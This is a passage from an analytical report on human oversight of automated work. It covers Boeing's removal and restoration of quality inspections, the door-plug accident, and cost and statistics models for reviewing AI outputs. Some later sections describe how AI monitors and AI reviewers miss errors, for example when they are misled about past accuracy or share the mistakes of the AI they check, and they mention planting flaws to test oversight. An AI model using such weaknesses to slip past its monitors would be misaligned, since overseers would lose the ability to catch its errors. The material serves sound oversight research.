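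None of those job cuts can be tied to AI. Neither McKinsey nor the managers at the 2026 conference describe any technician losing a job to AI, and Delta's head of predictive engineering, Alice Belcher, said that it helps staff find information faster. Such cuts may still have happened, since nobody was counting layoffs and managers have a reason to reassure their staff. But an employer that cannot fill its vacancies can use AI for years without dismissing anyone.

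McKinsey estimates that AI and other digital tools could raise output per technician by 15–35%. If an organisation is missing a fifth of the technicians it needs, the rest must each do 25% more to finish all the work, so a gain in that range could cover the shortage. Each technician would then be responsible for more work, and fewer people would be there to notice when something looked wrong.

An airline can also reduce checks without any new technology. In April 2024 the pilots' union at American Airlines told members that the airline had lengthened the time between routine inspections, shortened test flights after major maintenance, and ended overnight checks unless someone had reported a problem or scheduled work was due. The union also reported tools left in wheel wells and a "significant spike" in safety and maintenance problems, according to *American Airlines’ pilots union notes mounting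 safety issues* (2024), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.

American replied that it had an industry-leading safety management system and was in regular contact with regulators and unions. The union called management's initial response encouraging, and the FAA declined to comment directly on the allegations. The story gives no figures for the spike, and it doesn't link the changes to AI or establish that they caused the problems. If the union's description was accurate, the overnight check had become much less useful for finding unknown faults, because it usually happened only after someone had noticed a problem.

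### What people learn in the hangar

People who handle aircraft learn things they cannot learn from photographs, such as how a worn hinge feels or how much force a stiff control needs. EASA's inspectors have to move the controls as well as look at them. Photographs let a trainee study hundreds of lightning strikes in a week and compare them with an expert's verdicts, but someone who has only reviewed images would be poorly prepared to inspect a repaired rudder.

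Junior technicians still learn largely by working alongside experienced ones, and McKinsey notes that there are too few experienced mentors. Ryan Kee, a maintenance executive at the US regional airline CommuteAir, told the conference that AI could make this worse. If a tool always supplies the answer, he argued, staff may never learn why the answer is right or how to recognize a wrong one. His concern is a manager's opinion rather than a measured effect, but Bainbridge described the same loss of skill in control rooms.

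Reviewing images is also tiring in a different way. Mighty expects an inspector to review 500 to 1,500 photographs per inspection, without the breaks that come from walking round an aircraft or waiting for a lift. But reviewing images spares people from working at height, and the hours saved may give technicians more time for repairs that teach other skills.

### Vacant posts and cut posts

An unfilled post reduces the time available for checking just as much as a cut post does. European rules are meant to ensure that a staff shortage delays the work instead of weakening the checks. An organisation may carry out maintenance only when the necessary staff are available, and it must have a procedure for reassessing the planned work when a shift is short-staffed.

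Under EASA's guidance, a person may inspect their own critical work a second time if they are unexpectedly the only qualified person available. This exception does not apply if the organisation never assigned a suitable second person to the shift, so it does not cover a long-standing vacancy.

The rules protect only the checks they require. Suppose a shift of ten people spends 64 hours on maintenance, six on required inspections and ten on extra checks that the organisation has chosen to do. If two people are missing, the shift loses 16 of its 80 hours. Managers who follow the rules and want to limit delays will keep the required inspections, drop all the extra checks and postpone six hours of maintenance. The aircraft will still leave with every required signature.

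Whether an organisation loses knowledge depends more on why the post is empty. If an experienced technician retires, the organisation loses what that person knew, whether or not it advertises the job. If the organisation creates a new post to handle more aircraft and fails to fill it, nobody has left, but the existing staff have more to do.

An unfilled post is easier to notice than one that has been cut, because the organisation's staffing plan shows that someone is missing. European rules require an organisation to reassess its work when fewer people are available than planned. If managers remove the post from the plan, a fully staffed shift has fewer people but doesn't trigger a reassessment. The plan must still provide enough staff, but if it doesn't, someone has to make that case. The same problem can arise when a company removes inspections, as Boeing did in its factories from 2019.

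## Boeing's removal of quality inspections, 2019–2021

Boeing's case is relevant because the company used digital measuring devices and wrenches to justify removing a second person's check, and later restored many of the checks. The case involves building aircraft rather than maintaining them, and the tools were not modern AI.

### The plan

At the start of 2019, Boeing had just over 3,000 quality inspectors in the Seattle area. An inspector would typically check and sign for each job a mechanic finished. *Boeing revamps quality control* (Gates, 2019) reported that Boeing would cut about 450 of these posts that year and perhaps as many again in 2020. Boeing had told the machinists' union, the IAM, that thousands of checks were no longer necessary. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice president in charge, said the inspectors would move to other work. He came from the car industry and wanted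 mechanics to get every job right the first time.

One of the new tools measures the gaps where the wing of a 787 joins the fuselage. Boeing fills these gaps with shims, thin pieces made to fit. A mechanic used to push a gauge into the gap at each of 120 bolts, find the right thickness by trial and error, and write it in a ledger. An inspector then checked the work. With the new tool, the mechanic slides in an electronic ribbon that measures the gaps and sends the figures to the workshop that makes the shims. The tool halved the work, and the manager in charge said his team hardly ever had to reorder a shim.

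Inspectors kept checking every aircraft until Boeing's data showed few defects, then moved to occasional checks. That is a sensible way to introduce a tool like the ribbon. But the ribbon measures only the gap, and an inspector who came to check the gap might also have noticed a scratched plate or a dropped fastener.

Removing inspections also saved the time mechanics spent waiting for an inspector. Gonzalez-Beltran also argued that everybody had come to depend on a second person and that responsibility should go to the mechanic. People plausibly take less care when they expect someone else to find their mistakes, but he gave no figure for how much more careful mechanics would become.

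Mechanics would have had to improve a lot to make up for the lost inspections. Gonzalez-Beltran said inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects. If mechanics leave 100 defects and inspectors find 87, 13 remain. Without inspectors, mechanics would have to leave only 13 to get the same result. Boeing's internal figures showed 20% fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017, and a 20% reduction would leave 80. This comparison is harsh on Boeing, which planned to drop checks only where defects were already rare and had other checks later in production. Still, a check that finds 87% of defects is valuable, and missing the rest is a weak reason to remove it.

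### The union's objection and a failed audit

The union objected to the loss of jobs and doubted that defects had really fallen. Inspectors said managers pressed them to have defects fixed without recording them. One told Gates that a defect had not gone away but had "just stopped being documented." If so, Boeing was mistaking a drop in recorded defects for a drop in actual defects, and using it to justify still fewer checks.

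The month before, the FAA had confirmed one such case, in which employees reworked bundles of wiring after inspectors had given final acceptance, and left no record of the work. Gonzalez-Beltran called such cases isolated. They don't show how much of the 20% fall was false, and inspectors whose jobs were at risk had a reason to doubt the fall.

Boeing also had a long-standing audit system called Process Monitoring, in which an auditor from a separate department picked jobs at random and watched a mechanic do them. Gates's *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* describes the results for the 747, 767 and 777 in the last three months of 2018. Auditors watched 1,200 of 60,000 "Bond and Ground" jobs, which connect parts electrically so that lightning and static can leave the aircraft safely. Mechanics did 93% of the audited jobs properly, short of the required 95%.

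The sample was large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. If the sample was typical, mechanics did about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs wrongly, while the target allowed 3,000. The true number may have been higher, because people tend to take more care when an auditor is watching.

Boeing answered that the system "worked as designed" because it had found a problem, and that later checks ensured every aircraft met the requirements before delivery. The first claim is fair. After the failed audit, Boeing's rules required inspectors to resume checking all such jobs until ten aircraft in a row met the standard. For the 777 alone, that would have taken about 60 working days.

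A rule that requires a return to full inspection when an audit calls for it is a good safeguard as long as the company still has enough inspectors. A company that has cut a third of them may be unable to comply. Sampling also leaves most individual errors in place. The auditors saw 2% of the jobs, so any faults in the other 98% were left for later checks to find. The audit did not compare jobs done with and without the new tools, so it provides little evidence about their effect.

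### The regulator and the recall

Gonzalez-Beltran told Gates that the FAA "endorse and understand" the changes. But the FAA had written to him in November 2017 that replacing inspections with "verifications" based on data and analytical tools was "not acceptable", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024). Boeing promised in January 2018 to revise the relevant documents.

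By the union's count, Boeing removed 3,200 of the 14,300 inspections on each 737 MAX between 2017 and 2019. In April 2019, it agreed to let a union committee review the changes and take objections directly to the FAA (Tully, 2024, *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union*). In the second half of 2020, committee members filed four complaints covering ten cases.

The FAA ruled on the removals in May 2021. It found that Boeing had given inspection work to mechanics without the right training or certification, and had no process for deciding when business reasons justified removing a mandatory inspection. It also objected to inspectors accepting tests of aircraft systems based on documents alone, writing that inspectors who had not witnessed a test could not verify that the recorded data were accurate.

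By then Boeing was already restoring inspections, according to IAM District 751's *AeroMechanic* (2021), and had recalled some inspectors, who attended an orientation on 23 April. *AeroMechanic* also reported that Boeing had often failed to tell mechanics that inspectors no longer checked their work, or to train them for the change. Mechanics who still expected a second check had no reason to become more careful, so Boeing's argument about responsibility could not have applied to them.

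Nobody has given a reliable count of the inspectors who left or returned. A union spokeswoman could not supply one, according to a news report quoted in the blog post *Boeing Still Can’t Build Planes, Part 4⁹*. Some inspectors may have lost their posts because Boeing was building far fewer aircraft at the time. Regulators had grounded the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, and the pandemic had cut demand.

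The FAA ruled on authority, training and procedure, not on the number of faults, so the reversal does not prove that more defects escaped. One FAA official later said that the agency didn't care who did the inspecting, but that the people who took it over were less skilled than their predecessors. Another said the cuts "could have been impactful" for safety or quality. Boeing's head of quality, Elizabeth Lund, said the company was undoing much of the programme and had not properly examined the risks. These statements appear in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024).

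The FAA told the subcommittee that Boeing had since corrected the problems. Boeing's quality department must now assess the risk before it assigns an inspection to mechanics, and someone else must approve the result. In September 2024, some employees who made parts and sub-assemblies were still allowed to inspect their own work.

In January 2024, Boeing announced that it had 20% more quality inspectors than in 2019 (Boeing, 2024). Tully puts the total at about 3,600 and says the increase was measured from the peak before the pandemic. The number per aircraft had grown even more, because Boeing was building fewer 737s than in 2018. These figures don't show how experienced the new inspectors were, or how many of the old checks they did.

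### The door-plug accident

Boeing published the 20% figure ten days after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. The aircraft was climbing away from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the US, concluded that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

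The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs what happened at the factory in Renton, near Seattle. On 18 September 2023, somebody opened the plug so that a contractor could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which lists the parts taken off and the inspections needed once they are back on, but nobody created one. The next day somebody closed the plug without its bolts, and no inspector checked it. Investigators could not establish who had opened or closed the plug.

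Other people had a chance to notice the fault. A technician saw the plug open and strapped it out of the way. On the evening of 19 September, employees discussing the cabin interior exchanged a photograph of the closed plug, which showed bolts missing from all three visible locations. They may not have known what should have been there, because opening a plug was rare and the worker who usually did it was on leave. People are only likely to catch a fault by chance if they know what the finished job looks like, and those who saw this plug were working on something else.

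On 20 September, a quality inspector signed off the final step for the insulation in that area. She checked that the rivet work had all its signatures but did not look at the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug. One record was missing from the paperwork because nobody had created it. The plug then moved upwards over many flights, by amounts too small for a routine preflight inspection to detect. The accident happened 108 days after the plug was closed.

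The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, with ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* does not connect the accident to the 2019 cuts in its conclusion, summary of findings or 19 new recommendations. Boeing's procedures still called for an inspection after someone refitted a plug. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) explains that this inspection did not happen because the record that would have triggered it did not exist. Restoring every inspection Boeing had cut would not by itself have produced that record.

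Years of pressure to reduce inspections may have contributed indirectly, for example by making people readier to trust paperwork, but that is speculation. The loss of experienced workers is a much better supported explanation. A Boeing executive told the NTSB that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to 25–30% in a decade. The company had reduced staff after the 737 MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. Lund knew of no assessment of the risks of this change. The accident therefore shows what can happen when an organisation loses people who know the work, but technology did not replace them.

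The missing bolts also show a limit of sampling, which can reveal that mechanics get a common job wrong 7% of the time but will usually miss a single dangerous mistake. Airlines inspected 169 other aircraft of the same type and found the bolts in place on all of them. Gonzalez-Beltran had wanted inspectors to check some parts once in every 100 or 1,000. If they had checked one randomly chosen plug in every 100, they would have had a 1% chance of checking the bad one.

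Another 2019 tool, a digital wrench that tracks whether a mechanic has tightened every nut in a set sequence, probably would not have helped either, because it can detect a missed step only if someone has entered the job.

### Inspections and tools since the accident

Adding inspectors is not enough if they accept bad practice. In an audit that began three days after the accident, the FAA watched a mechanic measure a gap with a one-inch piece of ruler from his wallet. He had used it for at least three years, and a quality inspector had seen him do so. An approved electronic gauge, the kind of tool Boeing introduced in 2019, would have been better than the ruler and the inspector who tolerated it.

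Boeing has since added inspections at nine critical points in production and put its own inspectors into the factory of its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. At Renton, about a dozen workers now search each new fuselage for defects, spending about two hours on the interior and most of a day on the exterior, according to the Oman Observer's *Boeing tackles quality with a ‘war on defects’* (2025). A new member of the door team must perform each task ten times under supervision. Only people with extra training can start a removal, and Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* says the company audits removal records at random. Those audits can find a badly completed record, but somebody has to look at the aircraft to find a removal that has no record.

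Boeing reports that defects in 737 fuselage assembly have fallen by an average of 40% from their 2025 level. This is better evidence of improved quality than the 20% fall in 2018, because the company has added inspection points, which would normally increase the number of defects found. But Boeing does not explain how it counts defects.

The FAA has also increased its own checks. The Air Current reports that the agency has about 53 inspectors at Boeing's and Spirit's factories, up from 24 before the accident. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and has since raised the limit to 47, according to Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026).

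Some of Boeing's newer tools help inspectors without replacing them. Inspectors used to type in most of the 737's part serial numbers. Now they photograph the label, and AI reads the number, checks it against a database and enters it in the aircraft's log. Boeing's *Engineers use photo-driven AI to simplify part validation* (2025) reports that this saves more than 17 hours per aircraft. Boeing introduced the tool in January 2024, so it had started developing it before the accident.

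An inspector using this tool still has to go to the part and look at it, and may notice that it is damaged or badly fitted. At 47 aircraft a month, the tool would save about 800 hours, roughly the work of five inspectors. Boeing says inspectors can spend that time on more critical tasks, but it could instead employ five fewer people.

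## How many people oversight needs, and what they cost

Boeing's photo tool saves the time of five inspectors, and whether Boeing should keep them depends on what their checks are worth. Any organisation that automates a task faces the same question about three groups: people who check the AI's outputs, people who measure how often it is wrong, and fallback staff who could do the work by hand.

The table applies this to the AI from the first section, which makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. The table assumes each person costs $300 a day, which is 7.5 hours at $40 an hour, including benefits. The hourly rate is the one that *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes for people who review US food-benefit payments.

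| Headcount | People in the example | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 84 to check everything, or 20 to check 24% | $25,200 or $6,000 |
| Measuring | 1 | $300 |
| Fallback | About 310 available, whose regular practice takes up 31 full-time posts | $9,300 |

One person can do more than one of these jobs. For example, twenty reviewers who check randomly chosen decisions also measure the error rate, but they can no longer measure it if a manager sends them only doubtful cases.

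### Checking outputs

At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who makes 120 checks a day sees an average of 2.4 errors and, with a 90% catch rate, catches 2.16 of them. If the reviewer costs $300 a day, that is about $139 per error caught. Employing the reviewer saves money or breaks even if an error that escapes costs, on average, at least $139 more than fixing it beforehand.

| AI error rate | Errors caught per reviewer a day | Break-even cost of an escaped error |
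|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.16 | $139 |
| 1% | 1.08 | $278 |
| 0.26% | 0.28 | $1,068 |

A better AI therefore makes each reviewer look less valuable. If reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare, as radiologists do with cancers, the threshold rises further. At a 1% error rate and an 80% catch rate, the threshold is about $313.

For ordinary mistakes, this is a sound reason to employ fewer reviewers. But an average calculated from logged errors can miss rare, severe ones. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $50 each and the other costs $200,000. The average is then about $250, so a reviewer who catches 2.16 errors a day saves $540 a day. Over a working year of 230 days, the reviewer catches about 500 errors, with a 61% chance that none is severe. A manager who estimates the average from the log of a year without a severe error will get $50, conclude that the reviewer saves $108 a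 day, and cut the post.

If a new version of the AI makes half as many errors but just as many severe ones, the reviewer catches only 1.08 errors a day. These would have cost about $450 each on average, so the daily saving is still $486. An organisation should therefore estimate the number and cost of severe errors separately instead of assuming that they fall in proportion to total errors.

A similar calculation shows whether AI help is worthwhile in the first place. Lijo applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants who used GPT-4 finished a task 11.5 minutes sooner but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The help saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The researchers had chosen a task that GPT-4 did badly, and current models are much better, so the result is useful mainly as an example of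 the method.

### Measuring the error rate

If the AI's true error rate is q, the chance that n correct checks find no error is (1 − q)ⁿ. When they find none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Reviewer-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2.5 | $750 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 25 | $7,500 |
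| 0.01% | 30,000 | 250 | $75,000 |

Even an AI with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the second row, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 checks without an error. A test that allows one error needs about 4,750 checks, or 40 reviewer-days. Both tests also cover only the overall error rate. To show a rate below 0.1% in each of the EU's 24 official languages, a platform would need 72,000 checks, or 600 reviewer-days.

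After the AI passes its tests, someone has to keep measuring its error rate. One person who checks 120 random decisions a day would record about 11 errors a week at a 2% error rate and about 22 if the rate doubled, so they would probably notice the change within a week. If the rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the same person would record about four errors a month instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

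*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same mathematics to plan audits of whether people have properly reviewed AI research. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 2% would fail, the same chance requires 228 audits. The paper therefore suggests selecting projects both at random and by warning signs when failures are rare.

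These calculations assume that the checkers are right. If they wrongly marked 1% of correct decisions as errors, an AI with a true error rate of 0.1% would appear to have a rate of about 1.1%. A second person could remove most of these false alarms by reviewing every reported error, and 3,000 checks would produce only about 33. Estimating how many errors the checkers miss is harder. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that when the checkers' reliability is unknown, one label per output is generally not enough to determine the AI's accuracy. An organisation then needs repeated labels or an expert to settle doubtful cases.

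It can also plant faults to test the reviewers, and should budget for them separately. If each fault takes 15 minutes to prepare and three to check, 100 faults a quarter would take about five reviewer-days, or $1,500. If the reviewers caught 90, the true catch rate would probably lie between 82% and 95%. Someone also has to keep the planted decisions from reaching customers.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how AI monitors now do most of the reviewing of AI research inside frontier AI companies and pass possible problems to people. It proposes planting flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people, and notes that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

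### Keeping people who can do the work

Doing a task by hand usually takes longer than checking it. In GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks that OpenAI announced in 2025, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's version, according to Lijo. At that ratio, a decision that takes three minutes to check takes about 11 minutes to make, and making 10,000 decisions a day by hand requires about 310 people. The 20 reviewers left after the staff cut could make only about 650 a day, or 6.5% of them.

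The same ratio determines whether AI saves money when people check every output. Replacing 310 people with 84 checkers saves nearly three-quarters of the staff cost. If checking took as long as deciding, full review would save nothing. *The Checking Problem* (2026) says that a tool for pulling facts out of documents pays for itself even under full review, but a tool for work that depends heavily on judgement does not.

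Few organisations will want to keep 310 people on standby for a failure. A cheaper plan is to staff only for the decisions that cannot wait. If those are a fifth of the total, about 62 people are enough.

One way to keep people who can catch an AI's errors is a rota in which staff who now have other jobs regularly return to the old task. The safety rules for reactor operators and pilots suggest how much practice they would need. Gan and Gan (2026) note in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts a quarter in the role, about a tenth of full-time hours. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. If 310 people each spent a tenth of their time on the old task, the rota would use the equivalent of 31 full-time posts and cost $9,300 a day.

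That is about $2.3 million over 250 working days. If the organisation expects to switch the AI off for five days a year, the rota keeps 50,000 decisions from being delayed, at a cost of about $47 each. Many organisations would sensibly let customers wait instead. But the people on the rota would also make about 1,000 decisions a day, and if they did not see the AI's answers first, comparing their decisions with the AI's would help to measure its error rate.

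Redoing a task independently can reveal errors that reviewing the existing work misses. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that checks data-analysis tasks by having an AI solve them again without seeing the reference answer. When an AI inspector read the reference analysis instead, it found 57% of the defects that independent work revealed and entirely missed 32%. Many of these analyses were internally consistent, but the evidence also supported another answer. The comparison favours independent work because it leaves out any defects that only the inspector would have found.

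Training new people takes too long to help in a sudden failure, since a two-week outage would be over before anyone finished three months of training. Existing skills also fade in the meantime. In Gan and Gan's example, training takes four periods to have an effect, and a tenth of existing skill is lost each period. To meet its target throughout, an organisation has to start with 37% more skill than the target, which here means the equivalent of about 425 practised people instead of 310.

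Under a reserve contract, an organisation pays former employees or an outside firm to be available at short notice. This may cost less than a rota, but the contract has to cover regular practice, or the reserves may forget how to do the work. A supplier may also have promised the same people to several clients, who will all call at once if they use the same AI and it fails. A second AI from another developer is a cheaper reserve against an outage, though it may share some of the first one's faults.

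Gan and Gan also show why a well-run organisation might let its reserve decline. In their model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, and the organisation chooses how much human practice to pay for. They find 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the weakest. But with the best checker, human skill adds so little that the organisation pays for no routine practice. When that checker first fails, the people who worked with it find only 21.5% of errors, while those used to the weakest checker find 75%.

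These figures come from chosen assumptions, not from observing a workplace. In the model, the organisation with the better checker has lower expected costs overall. By spending about 15% more, that organisation could keep enough skill to find half of all errors during any failure. It could also ask people to raise the alarm more readily. Accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% would raise the share of errors found at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, but would also cause many more needless investigations.

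### How much checking to buy

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the choice as a problem of minimising total cost. For a level of automation A, the cost of each decision is

TC(A) = C_auto(A) + C_oversight(A) + P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

The first two terms are the costs of running the AI and of human oversight. P(F) is the chance that the AI fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure then causes harm, and E[S | H] is the average cost of that harm. More automation saves money but leaves more failures uncaught. Total cost is lowest when the saving from a little more automation equals the extra expected harm.

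That point moves towards less automation when harm causes greater losses, when the AI fails more often, or when each step of automation makes a failure much more likely to do damage. In the model, a budget is best split between a better AI and better oversight so that the last dollar spent on each prevents the same amount of loss.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the model with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They estimate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing to about $45 million. Most of the inputs are assumptions, and they infer a 98% chance of failure from a single update that failed, which is unsound. The example supports their point that oversight can be worth a lot of money, but not their claim that organisations spend too much on improving models and too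 little on oversight.

The table shows the model's results for the 10,000 decisions when reviewers choose at random which ones to check. The total cost is the reviewers' pay plus the cost of the errors that nobody catches.

| Cost of an escaped error | No reviewers | 20 reviewers | 84 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10,000 | $13,850 | $26,200 |
| $300 | $60,000 | $53,100 | $31,200 |

The cheapest choice is to check nothing when an error costs less than $139 and everything when it costs more. Twenty reviewers are never the best number, because each additional reviewer catches as many errors as the one before. Checking only some decisions makes sense only if the organisation can send the riskiest ones to its reviewers first.

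### Choosing which outputs to check

Suppose half of the 200 daily errors are among the 2,400 decisions that a risk score ranks as riskiest. Twenty reviewers who check those decisions catch 90 errors, or 4.5 each, and their break-even point falls to $67. Reviewers who check the remaining decisions catch only about 1.4 errors each, so their break-even point rises to $211. If an escaped error costs $139, the organisation should employ 20 reviewers and leave the remaining decisions unchecked.

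Chohlas-Wood simulated this kind of selection for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of the money paid will have to cover part of the benefits themselves. This could cost some states more than a billion dollars a year.

The simulation used public records of errors from 2024 to compare three ways of checking cases before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranked cases by risk and people searched the riskiest. In the second, an AI read every file and flagged specific discrepancies for people to check. In the third, people checked the AI's flags in order of risk, then searched the riskiest cases that had no flags.

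Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below the limit, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. In the typical jurisdiction where both the combined method and risk scores alone worked, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much. The AI flags missed undisclosed jobs, which leave no trace in an applicant's file. Massachusetts ran out of flags before reaching the target, but California reached it using flags with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed.

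Part of the sevenfold difference comes from assuming that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. For each minute spent on real errors, reviewers therefore correct 3.2 times as many when the errors are flagged. Nobody has shown that an AI can flag these errors so reliably. But the combined method was still cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative assumption that Chohlas-Wood tried.

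An AI's own confidence can also decide which outputs go to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated how confident it was, and a person would review any answer below a chosen threshold. If a share c of answers goes through without review and a share a of those is right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

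R = ca + (1 − c)h

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the pair from the first section whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, were both right about 73% of the time without review. But to show reliability of at least 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% reviewed because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. By the formula, about 84% of the answers Sonnet 5 could release without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. With 10,000 outputs a day and three minutes a check, Sonnet 5 would need 25 reviewers and GPT-5.4 would need 33, a difference of about $2,400 a day.

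Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the hypothetical reviewers in this study would get 90% of their cases right. Comparing systems at a single target can also mislead. Of two other systems with identical accuracy, the one with the better confidence signal needed review for 61.9% of cases, against 33.9% for the other, because the available thresholds put it well past the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, none of which worked as a threshold, so people would have had to review every case.

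A small change to the set-up can also greatly alter the workload. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) compares eight versions of a GPT-4o-based system that sorted questions to the British prime minister by topic. Their accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the same review threshold flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of their outputs. In the example with 10,000 decisions, the lowest rate would require one reviewer and the highest would require 35. This gap arose partly because the software sometimes read the confidence score before the model had reached its final answer, but a real company could easily make the same mistake.

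Sending a case to a person only when several versions disagree would also miss many errors. All eight versions agreed with one another but not with the human label on 191 of the 1,199 questions they all answered. An organisation that selects cases by risk therefore still needs to check a random sample of the outputs rated safe, or its error figures will leave out the errors that the risk score misses.

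### When outputs arrive faster than people can check them

Eighty-four reviewers can check 10,080 decisions a day, which leaves almost no spare time at a volume of 10,000. If volume rises to 11,000, the backlog grows by 920 a day and reaches a full day's work after 11 days. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way systems of AI agents can fail.

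When reviewers fall behind, an organisation can slow the AI, add staff or let reviewers hurry. Hurrying is easiest because it needs nobody's approval, but it lowers the catch rate without anyone deciding to do so. A rule made in advance can prevent this. For example, once 2,000 decisions are waiting, the software might release new ones only as fast as reviewers clear them. The rule might also require managers to call in people from the fallback rota, who already know the work, if the queue lasts a week.

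Where delay does harm, as it would to a family waiting for food benefits, an organisation should pay for extra staff rather than make a rule of slowing the AI, and should decide beforehand which low-risk outputs may go unchecked. With 92 reviewers instead of 84, people would be busy 91% of the time instead of 99%, which would leave enough slack to absorb most ordinary fluctuations.

Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if volume keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, the 84 reviewers would need to increase to about 240 after four years. Naito calculates that, at that rate, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years, and therefore favours capping the amount of work admitted to review. A company that controls how many decisions its AI makes can do this more easily than a patent office can.

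### AI as the reviewer

If people are too slow or too expensive, another AI could do the checking. Lijo tested this on short financial briefs, each with nine figures taken from company filings. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. The low rate with one lookup reflects how little a single lookup covers, and isn't evidence that the AI judged what it saw poorly.

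The reviewer missed more errors when it was told that the drafts were more accurate than they were. For 40 drafts with an error rate of 30%, Lijo told it that the rate was 3%. It made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it had the true rate, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. Telling it to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified barely helped. AI reviewers therefore need an accurate error rate, just as people do, unless the company makes them check every line, which may be cheap.

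AI reviewers can work well under favourable conditions. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) combined automated tests with an AI reviewer and stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in scientific code. Without the AI reviewer, most of the defects got through. The models that caught the most defects also rejected sound work most often.

An AI reviewer also needs to know what the work was supposed to achieve. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted faults in 47 software designs. In one, a developer had asked for pending commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design specified five minutes. Reviewers that saw only the design found one of 423 such conflicts, while reviewers that also had the earlier conversation found 416. Farrag's choice of conflicts largely determined the first result, because the design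 alone did not reveal them. The second result shows that the reviewers were able to find the conflicts once they had the necessary information.

A five-stage AI review took five times as long as a single AI reviewer and found fewer of the faults visible in the design (79%, compared with 88%). *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small test in which AI review caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge each bug required. Ordinary software may be safer for catching known kinds of fault. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two small AI models accepted all 24 network reports that researchers had deliberately altered, even though a fixed rule could detect the defect in each one.

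Errors also have to be fixed once they are found. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that AI agents almost always checked their own work, but fixed only about half of the wrong results they identified. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. The study concluded that a separate AI judge reading this evidence could have caught many of the errors. This is a good argument for AI review, as long as the judge can stop or correct the work.

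#### Errors that AI systems share

The most serious objection to AI reviewers is that they may make the same mistakes as the AI they check. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test. The standard formula for the number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

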